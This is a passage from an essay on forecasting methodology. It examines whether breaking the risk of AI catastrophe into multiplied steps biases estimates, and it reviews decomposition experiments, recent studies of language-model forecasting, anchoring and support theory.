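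How much missing routes matter depends on the event. A candidate can't win a nomination without delegates, and Yudkowsky himself says that missing routes played no critical part in Silver's forecast. When an outcome could hardly happen without the listed steps, a low product is more likely due to bad conditioning than to missing routes.

### In defence of multiplying

By the chain rule, if every step is necessary and every probability is right given the earlier steps, the product is right too, however many steps there are. If the product is too low, at least one step is unnecessary or at least one probability is too low, and a critic should be able to say which.

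Several readers made this complaint about the example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly. He called a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". It used about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that the method can be misused, but he had already revised his model after an earlier discussion. He had removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed, because slight excess caution at each would have added up. He had also cut most of the probability he had assigned to failures not on his list, because the discussion had made him more confident that the list was complete.

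One reader still found Kaufman's numbers plausible and couldn't see the three errors in them. Another thought the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurred the difference between using stages and using them badly, so that critics could object to the stages without addressing the argument. A third made the best case for Yudkowsky's side. Kaufman's estimates implied about a 3% chance that someone gets frozen and stays frozen without a mishap. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of most of the later steps. It is hard to work through all such explanations for 30 steps.

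In the same discussion, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, recalled that the top forecasters there used staged estimates "all the time". This is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence that the method can be useful to skilled forecasters.

Judging the whole at once can make the answer too high. A vivid story about an AI takeover may feel likely because each event leads naturally to the next, and the listener may not notice how many events have to happen. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, which is impossible. Multiplying the probabilities shows how many events the catastrophe requires. Somebody who is 95% sure of a catastrophe that requires five events must be about 99% sure of each, on average, but may not be willing to claim that much confidence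 when asked about each event separately.

Splitting an event into alternatives can make its estimated probability too high, just as splitting it into steps can make it too low. If there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. A forecaster who gives each route 2%, because they are reluctant to go lower, will get 18%. Arguments that risk is high because many things could go wrong are open to this error, even when they don't include numbers. Avoiding the catastrophe also requires many things to happen, since every route has to fail, so whichever outcome a forecaster describes in this way will tend to look unlikely.

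### Giving each step a range

The health economist Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people who worry about AI intuitively overestimate the risk, which is the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes. The essay won a third prize in a 2023 contest for challenges to a major funder's views on AI, although the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

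Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's model, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. They also directly estimated the chance that out-of-control AI would then cause a catastrophe.

| | All 42 | Experts |
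|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Product of the average steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

In both groups the product is about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct estimate. Bates considers the two roughly the same and takes this as a sign that people answered consistently. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction, but it could come from averaging the answers of people who are each consistent, as with the three-person panel earlier.

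Bates then asked what happens if nobody knows the right probability for each step, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the totals were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

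The totals bunch near zero because one very low answer makes the product low, however high the other answers are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% leaves the total there. Bates summarised the range by the geometric mean of the odds, which gave a probability of 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was just under 10%.

Those two averages measure different things. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is either 1% or 39%, with equal probability. By the law of total probability, the forecaster's headline estimate should be the ordinary mean, 20%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 7%, and a forecaster who sold bets on catastrophe at that price would expect to lose money. The same reasoning applies to Bates's results. If 5% of the simulated worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage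 points to the headline estimate, which is more than 1.6%.

Another objection is that the simulation mixes different people's answers. Suppose one respondent gives all six steps 20% and another gives them all 95%. Their own totals are close to zero and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If the simulation draws each step from either of them at random, the mean total falls to 3.6%, because it ignores the correlation between steps and mostly combines low answers for some steps with high answers for others. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised it to roughly 7%.

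So the 1.6% figure doesn't show that someone with a direct estimate of 23% should lower it to 1.6%. Bates's better point is that if the risk is probably very small but might be very large, it is worth finding out which, because a policy designed for a moderate risk may suit neither case.

### The argument over a 2.6% estimate

The dispute resumed in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five stages, each a way for humanity to escape given that the earlier ones have failed.

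| Way to escape | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better safety methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chances of failure multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog first put the last one at 70%, then raised it to 80% after learning that an advanced AI model could probably run on a personal computer. That change raised the product from about 2.3% to 2.6%, and he did not adjust another stage to offset it.

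Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that the estimate makes all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this criticism and agreed that enough stages and enough false modesty can make anything look improbable. But he said that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier stages failed, and that people can also go wrong by not multiplying at all. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest.

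Harms answers that a forecaster can say "given the earlier stages" without having imagined those stages properly. He singles out a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", meaning a general estimate that doesn't depend on the details. He imagines a forecaster who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. Multiplying those chances implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The example shows that careless conditioning can distort an estimate, but here it makes the risk too high rather than too low.

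Conditioning matters most in the middle stages. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem may be harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and better methods less likely to solve it. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%. People who have left the problem unsolved for this long may also be bad at responding to near misses, and also lowering the chance that they respond effectively from 60% to 30% brings the total to 9.1%. But these reductions don't necessarily follow, since failure at one stage might instead alarm people enough to improve their chances at the next.

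Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. One person might use an obedient AI for mass murder, a single rogue system might succeed even if most are safe, or people might lose control gradually. Bentham's Bulldog had already given misuse and other routes a separate probability of about 8%, so his 2.6% didn't need to include misuse, but it isn't his total for AI catastrophe. The two figures together come to more than 10%.

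The probabilities of 30% and 40% are certainly in the middle of the scale. Harms, who is much more pessimistic, would say they are too low, while someone who thinks ordinary training is almost sure to work would say 30% is far too high. Calling them timid can't settle who is right, because whether they are timid depends on what the correct probabilities are.

### When the direct estimate is higher

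The earlier forecaster's three steps multiply to 5%, but the forecaster puts the overall risk at 10%. Yudkowsky would distrust the 5%, whereas Bates would distrust the 10% on the grounds that intuition handles chains of uncertain steps badly.

Before keeping the 10%, the forecaster needs to explain the 5-percentage-point gap. One step might deserve a much higher probability once the earlier ones have happened, caution might have made the estimates for several likely steps slightly too low, or catastrophe might be possible without following the listed steps. If the forecaster can't find any of these problems, the headline estimate should probably come down. Citing the "multiple-stage fallacy" without naming a faulty input is a convenient excuse for anchoring, because a forecaster could use it to defend any headline estimate against any set of components.

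Merging steps can help locate the disagreement. The last two steps in this chain, at 40% and 25%, multiply to 10%. The forecaster could set that figure aside and estimate both steps together, as the probability that a system pursues unintended aims and countermeasures fail, given that companies build AI capable of overpowering human institutions. An answer of 20% would account for the whole gap, since multiplying it by the 50% chance that companies build such AI gives 10%, which matches the direct estimate. The forecaster would then know to look for evidence about those two steps, especially about how countermeasures would perform against the systems most likely to need them.

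Forecasters should also run these checks when the product is higher than the headline estimate, because looking for errors only in products that seem too low will push their estimates up, whatever the evidence.

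## Experiments comparing decomposed and direct judgment

When direct and decomposed estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe disagree, nobody can check which tends to be closer to the truth. But since the 1970s, psychologists have compared the two methods on questions with known answers. They ask people for a total and for its parts, combine the parts by arithmetic, and compare the errors. The results depend mainly on whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and probably also on whether the parts are averaged or multiplied.

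### Estimating quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities each, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students, chosen at random, estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, which for tobacco included the population, the percentage of people who smoked cigarettes and the number of cigarettes each smoker smoked per day.

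The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or low scores 10. They tested three groups of students, which gave 13 comparisons between the two methods. Decomposition did significantly better in nine comparisons and worse in only one, where it scored 6.0 and direct estimation scored 5.9.

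Decomposition helped most on the questions that students knew least about. In the first group, the median direct estimate for tobacco was off by a factor of 103, and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2.1. The third group's figures were 9.0 and 5.7, so the gain varied considerably between groups. Most students already had a fair idea of how many families lived in the United States, and decomposition hardly improved their estimates for that question.

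In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether decomposition helps only when a quantity is both very large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and gave them ten problems, again comparing direct estimates with decomposed ones. The table shows the typical factor by which each group was wrong.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
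|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
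| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large quantities, and three of those improvements were statistically clear. It worsened estimates of three of the four small ones, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically clear on its own. In that problem, people started from the population of the United States, which many of them didn't know well, and worked down to a few thousand immigrants. Their estimates of each part varied as much as direct estimates of the answer, and multiplying them compounded the errors.

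MacGregor and Armstrong expect decomposition to work when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

Very large numbers meet the first condition because people have little feel for them. One of the 1975 questions asked how many postcards high-school students had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published article misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and later writers repeated the error without noticing it.

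Decomposing did less to improve people's sense of how accurate they were, reducing their overconfidence only slightly. On average, people who estimated directly thought there was a 39% chance that an answer was within 10% of the truth, and 11% of their answers were. Those who decomposed thought there was a 33% chance, and 9% of their answers were that close.

In a 1993 experiment, Hora, Dodd and Hora studied probability distributions for uncertain quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition also gave more accurate estimates in that experiment for three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

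Dividing a judgment into familiar parts doesn't always improve it. In two experiments in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997), advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. They gave ranges as well as single figures, and the ranges were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates. Neither dividing the project into tasks nor training in estimation widened the ranges enough to fix this, but pushing the students to name generous upper and lower limits helped. The students had apparently not thought of enough ways for the work to go wrong, and listing the tasks doesn't identify them.

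### Estimating probabilities

Experiments on probabilities are closer to AI risk, but the two best-known results conflict. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions in two experiments. For the decomposed version, the researchers chose a related event and asked how probable the answer was given each possible outcome of that event. The researchers then combined these conditional probabilities mathematically, much as a forecaster would average the risk over slow and rapid AI progress.

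The students filled in the questionnaire more than once, so the researchers could measure reliability, meaning how closely the students repeated their own answers. The researchers measured accuracy with a squared-error score. The decomposed estimates were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) had reported no such benefit. The 36 participants forecast real events, some simple and some compound. For the compound events, the researchers compared the participants' direct forecasts with forecasts calculated from their marginal and conditional probabilities, using rules such as the chain rule.

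The recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones (forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time). They also had no better resolution, meaning they were no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't by assigning them higher probabilities. Participants forecast compound events directly about as well as simple ones, which surprised the researchers. If people can judge a combination of events as well as a single event, there is little for decomposition to correct.

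Wright and colleagues also found that coherence and accuracy were not closely related. This is consistent with the accuracy argument for coherence, which doesn't imply that the more coherent of two people will forecast better.

A more recent experiment shows how much an estimate can depend on the rule for combining its components. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in Spain in April 2019 about three decisions that well-known people might make in the next 30 days. One question was whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election. Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for May to call an election, and how likely she was to succeed.

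If May's actual chance of success was higher than the minimum chance she would accept, she should have been more likely than not to act. By this test, about 30% of the direct estimates were on the wrong side of 50%, and nearly 64% of participants made at least one such mistake. The researchers then applied four formulas to the same pairs of components and compared the results with the direct estimates by *Brier score*, the average of the squared errors described earlier. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

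Three formulas beat the direct estimates. The fourth did worse. It treats the decision as certain whenever one component exceeds the other, so its forecasts are 0%, 50% or 100%. The other three give more moderate forecasts, and one of them always stays between 27% and 73%. About half of the recomposed forecasts scored worse than 0.25, so many participants would have gained from moving closer to 50%. Gomez and colleagues observed that the formulas helped the weaker forecasters and hurt the best ones, which is what one would expect if the formulas improved scores mainly by making forecasts more moderate. Three events are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

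At the end, participants answered the direct question again, and 69% gave the same answer as before. For many of them, the components already agreed with the direct answer, so this alone isn't evidence of anchoring. But the second round resolved few of the inconsistencies. Among answers that did change, the average Brier score improved by 0.05, so reconsidering a direct answer after estimating its components seems to have helped those who did it.

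### When errors cancel and when they compound

Part of the conflict between the 1988 and 1996 results may come from the arithmetic of combining component estimates. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, treat a stated probability as a measurement with some random error. Someone whose considered view is 40% might say 35% on Monday and 45% on Thursday. Their model expresses the random error of a recomposed estimate in terms of its components, so that one can compare it with the error of a direct estimate.

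Suppose there are two scenarios. The first has probability *w*, and the risks of catastrophe in the two are p₁ and p₂. If σ stands for the typical size (the standard deviation) of the random error in each of these three judgments, and the errors are independent, then approximately

(error of total)² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + (p₁ − p₂)²σ_w²

The first two terms are the errors in the two risks, which partly cancel because the forecaster averages them. The third is the error in the scenario weights, which matters more when the two risks are further apart. Suppose every judgment, including the direct one, has a typical error of 10 percentage points.

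| Scenario weights | Risk in each scenario | Errors in the two risks | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 30% and 50% | Independent | 7 points |
| 95% and 5% | 30% and 50% | Independent | 10 points |
| 50% and 50% | 10% and 90% | Independent | 11 points |
| 50% and 50% | 30% and 50% | Always the same | 10 points |

Decomposition improves on the direct estimate's 10-point error only in the first row. In the second, nearly all the weight is on one scenario, so errors have little chance to average out. In the third, the scenarios differ so much that a small mistake about which is more likely has a large effect. In the fourth, the errors in the two risk estimates never cancel, which might happen if a forecaster's mood affected both.

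In a chain, proportional errors add up instead of averaging out. The original three steps were 50%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to 5%. If the typical error in each step is a fifth of its value (10, 8 and 5 points) and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 35% of its value, or 1.8 points. If all three steps are a fifth too high, the total is 8.6%, and if all are a fifth too low, it is 2.6%.

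So multiplying made the error smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. Whether this is better than judging the whole directly depends on how much the direct estimate varies. A forecaster whose direct estimates could fall anywhere between 2% and 12% would probably do better by multiplying, while one whose estimates consistently fall between 4% and 6% would do worse.

Kleinmuntz and colleagues suggest that their method worked because combining the answers cancelled random errors and made people's judgments less extreme. Both reasons apply to averages. An average always lies between its components, whereas multiplying steps tends to give more extreme answers. This is a plausible explanation for why the recomposed forecasts of Wright and colleagues showed no gain, but the two studies also used different people and different questions.

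The model covers random error only, so it leaves out any consistent tendency to give likely steps too low a probability.

### Experiments with language models

Language models make these experiments much cheaper. A researcher can ask the same model hundreds of questions in both decomposed and direct form, without memory of the first answer affecting the second.

Simply telling a model to decompose a question seems to have little effect on its forecasting accuracy. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to decompose the event worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a step-by-step "Fermi estimate" worsened it by 0.008. Neither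 difference was statistically significant.

Prompting the models to use Bayesian reasoning significantly worsened their score, by 0.030. It also made their forecasts more extreme, with the average forecast 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. These models had no web search and are now far behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence about how current systems would respond.

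Later experiments built decomposition into the forecasting process. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions about late 2025. One model researched and forecast the subquestions, and another used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the decomposed version scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions.

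This gain is modest, and it could come from the structure the subquestions added or from the extra research done for them, which took place two days later. The final model also made a direct estimate from all the material as a whole, with better information, rather than calculating one from components.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, did calculate the total. Their system, AuditForecast, starts with a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one of how much a share price usually moves. It then looks for relevant facts the model leaves out, gives each a number by which to multiply the odds, and computes the answer:

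final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

The multipliers must not overlap. If the base probability is 5% and two reports each double the odds, the probability rises to 17.4%. If both reports describe the same event, the odds should double only once, to give 9.5%. AuditForecast therefore has to check that the base model doesn't already include any of the facts, and it has to merge or drop facts that share a cause.

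The researchers compared AuditForecast with an agent that searches the web, weighs the evidence in prose and picks a probability. They ran three language models on three sets of live questions, up to 831 in all, from April and May 2026. AuditForecast had the better overall Brier score in all nine comparisons. With GPT-5.4, for example, the score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from its rival Kalshi.

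Some of the improvement came from the quantitative model and the data it required the agent to look up. The multipliers also helped, since the full system outperformed its own base probability in every setting.

In *LEAP* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave the direct and decomposed methods the same evidence, to separate the effect of decomposition from that of better research. In the direct version, a language model read all the evidence and produced a forecast. In the decomposed version, the model read one item at a time and judged only how strongly that item supported each possible answer. A formula then combined these judgments with a starting probability. The decomposed version did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration.

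This is the cleanest evidence for decomposition among the recent studies. But both LEAP and AuditForecast split up the evidence about an event, not the steps leading to it. A comparable estimate of AI risk would start with a base rate and adjust it for each piece of news. It isn't clear what that base rate should be, and an error in it would carry through to the final estimate.

Choosing the components may itself be difficult. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models name a question's cruxes, the subquestions whose answers could change a forecast, in advance. They then compared these with the points on which the models' repeated forecasts disagreed. Before one basketball game, a model suggested free throws, but its forecasts differed on, among other things, whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

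The models' advance lists of cruxes were a poor guide to what their own forecasts varied on. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the two lists overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the cruxes between them at random. The shuffle shows only how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so this result doesn't mean a model would do better by naming cruxes at random.

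People may not all be equally bad at this, but someone who is could break an AI catastrophe into sensible-looking steps that have little to do with their own headline estimate. Either the steps or the headline estimate might then change while the other stayed fixed, without any deliberate adjustment.

### Chains of steps and AI catastrophe

None of these studies strongly tests the method people most often use for AI risk, multiplying the probabilities of several steps to get the probability of a single event. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this criticism of the older research, quoting a 2006 review which found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group of direct ones. The successes it lists were mostly in predicting time series, for example by estimating a trend and seasonal changes separately.

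A reader pointed out that the evidence against multiplying was equally weak, and the author changed the title to reflect that. The author still gives some weight to theoretical arguments against multiplying, such as Yudkowsky's. Another reader thought the answer must depend on whether a question has a helpful decomposition, and that research could at most show which questions do.

The comparison by Wright and colleagues is the closest to a direct test, and it found no difference between decomposed and direct judgment. But it had 36 participants and used simple compound events, so decomposition could still substantially help or hurt judgments about longer chains.

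The same post proposes that four forecasters spend less than six hours making about 70 forecasts, using a randomly chosen method for each. That would be too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the one Bosse and colleagues measured. Individual Brier scores in the prompt experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues had a standard deviation of around 0.16. With that spread and 35 forecasts for each method, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 between the methods' average scores, more than four times that gain.

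A larger experiment could still miss the errors that matter most for AI catastrophe, because mistakes about small probabilities barely change Brier scores. If the right answer is 5% and a forecaster says 8.6%, the expected score gets worse by only 0.0013. That is about a seventh of the 0.009 improvement from subquestions, even though the forecaster has overestimated the risk by more than 70%.

The large gains for quantities don't transfer easily either. They came from estimating numbers in the millions, where a direct guess can be wrong by a factor of 100. A 50% estimate can be too low by at most a factor of two. Very small probabilities are more comparable to those quantities, and MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people would tend to guess too high for figures like one in ten million, but they did not test any. A 0.01% risk of catastrophe within a year might be small enough to be comparable,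 but a 5% headline estimate isn't.

The bigger obstacle to applying these experiments to AI is that they used components people knew something about, such as populations, smoking habits and their own programming tasks. The experiments in which people made yes-or-no forecasts also combined only a few components. According to the 2006 review, decomposing can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people tire. Forecasters can compare the first step toward AI catastrophe, building sufficiently capable systems, with past progress. But they may find it no easier to judge whether countermeasures would fail against systems nobody has built yet than to judge the whole question.

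MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the true answer. Before relying on a decomposition, a group of people estimates both the total and the parts. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend using the direct estimates if they fall in a narrower range than the totals calculated from the parts. An AI risk panel could do the same. If its recomposed estimates were more scattered than its direct ones, the panel would have little reason to think the decomposition had made the question easier. Close agreement among the recomposed estimates wouldn't prove them right, since the panel might share a mistaken assumption.

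## Experiments on anchoring, unpacking and question format

A panel's estimates can also agree because its members all started from the same number. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. They have also found that people give different probabilities for the same event depending on how the question divides the possibilities and what form the answer must take.

### Starting numbers

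Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participants then estimated the percentage. Those who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw a 65 gave 45%. A 55-point difference between arbitrary starting numbers thus led to a 20-point difference between the median estimates. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

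Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring happens because people start from a number, adjust it towards something more sensible, and stop too soon. The number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first version and 512 for the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, so those who began with the large numbers had a higher starting point.

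Tversky and Kahneman used the same idea to explain an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| At least one red in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, so they chose the less likely bet both times. They seem to have started from the 90% or the 10% and adjusted too little. If so, people who directly estimate the overall probability of an AI catastrophe will tend to guess too high if they think of it as a chain of likely steps, and too low if they think of it as a long list of unlikely hazards, any of which would be enough.

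### Starting from one's own number

A forecaster who made an estimate last year already has a starting number. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied starting numbers that people come up with themselves. For example, a person asked at what temperature vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, realise that it is too high, and work down. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they found that people described adjusting from numbers like these but not from numbers the researchers supplied. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they found that the adjustments tended to fall short of the right answer, and that people who started from different numbers ended with different estimates.

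*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) describes people as adjusting from a starting value until they reach a plausible one. Suppose two forecasters find anything from 4% to 12% plausible given the evidence. One who starts at 2% would stop near 4%, and one who starts at 20% would stop near 12%, even though they agree about the evidence.

In later research, Simmons et al. (2010) argue that people adjust from both kinds of starting number in largely the same way. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated some of Epley and Gilovich's work in three studies with 657 people. Anchoring was robust with both kinds, and it didn't depend on how much people enjoy thinking, whether they were mentally busy, or whether the researchers had warned them about it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment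 Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed attempt to show that warnings help. Warning forecasters about anchoring is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

The anchoring effect has been replicated in much larger samples. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports repeats of 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. People who read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet estimated its height at 11,800 feet on average, while those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet estimated 34,500 feet. Both statements are true and carry a little information, but hardly enough to justify a threefold difference.

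The cause of anchoring is less clear. If people adjust gradually and stop too soon, hurrying them should leave their answers closer to the starting number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and couldn't confirm it. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The researchers would discard the current version of the model, though they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

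In these experiments, a number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the United Nations, so any influence it has is a mistake. But a forecaster's 5% from last year reflects what they knew then, and they should stay close to it if there has been little news. Anchoring means staying closer than the new evidence justifies, which is much harder to show.

The time between estimates may matter too. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* cites a 2008 study by Blankenship and colleagues in which anchoring was weaker after a week than immediately. A year might weaken it further, but forecasters with well-known estimates are often reminded of them.

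### Conservatism and public commitment

An estimate can also move too little because the forecaster underrates evidence in general. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and a third are another. Somebody draws 20 balls and gets 12 red and 8 white. If the urn was equally likely beforehand to be mostly red or mostly white, the odds are now 16 to 1 that it is mostly red, because each red ball doubles the odds and each white one halves them. People usually give much less extreme odds in problems like this, a tendency psychologists call *conservatism*.

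Conservatism and anchoring can look the same, since both leave a new estimate too close to the old one. Researchers can separate them by varying either the starting number or the strength of the evidence while holding the other fixed. The forecaster in the opening example revised every step but kept the total at 5%. Someone who was slow to respond to all evidence would have been slow to change the steps as well, so conservatism alone can't explain why only the total stayed the same.

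Alternatively, the forecaster may have changed their mind but be unwilling to say so. A person who has told journalists "25%" may repeat it to avoid looking inconsistent. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked people to judge the lengths of lines while others in the group gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down and signed their own judgments were less likely to go along with the group. Commitment made people more accurate here because their first answers were usually right, but it would make them just as likely to keep a wrong answer. An anonymous survey should remove most of the pressure to appear consistent, but it wouldn't remove anchoring, since the forecaster still remembers the old number.

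### Listing the possibilities

Engineers use a diagram called a *fault tree* to break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People attributed 7.8% of the failures to this last branch.

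Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the first group's answers, that category should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. People gave it about a sixth of the probability from the missing branches and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

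The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, s, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then

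s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Under the first inequality, naming the cases (*unpacking*) can increase support but not reduce it, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Under the second, judging the cases separately can increase the total further. When Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% and 53%.

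For AI, suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 19, which gives 1 / 20 = 5%. If someone then lists engineered pandemics, automated warfare and loss of control, and the support for catastrophe rises to 1.5, the estimate becomes 1.5 / 20.5, or 7.3%, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the world. Listing ways to avoid catastrophe, such as treaties, technical fixes and slow progress, could have the opposite effect. If that raised the support for "no catastrophe" to 28.5, the estimate would return to 5%.

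Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* that unpacking an event into atypical cases can lower its estimated probability, contrary to the first inequality. A list of far-fetched AI disasters might therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

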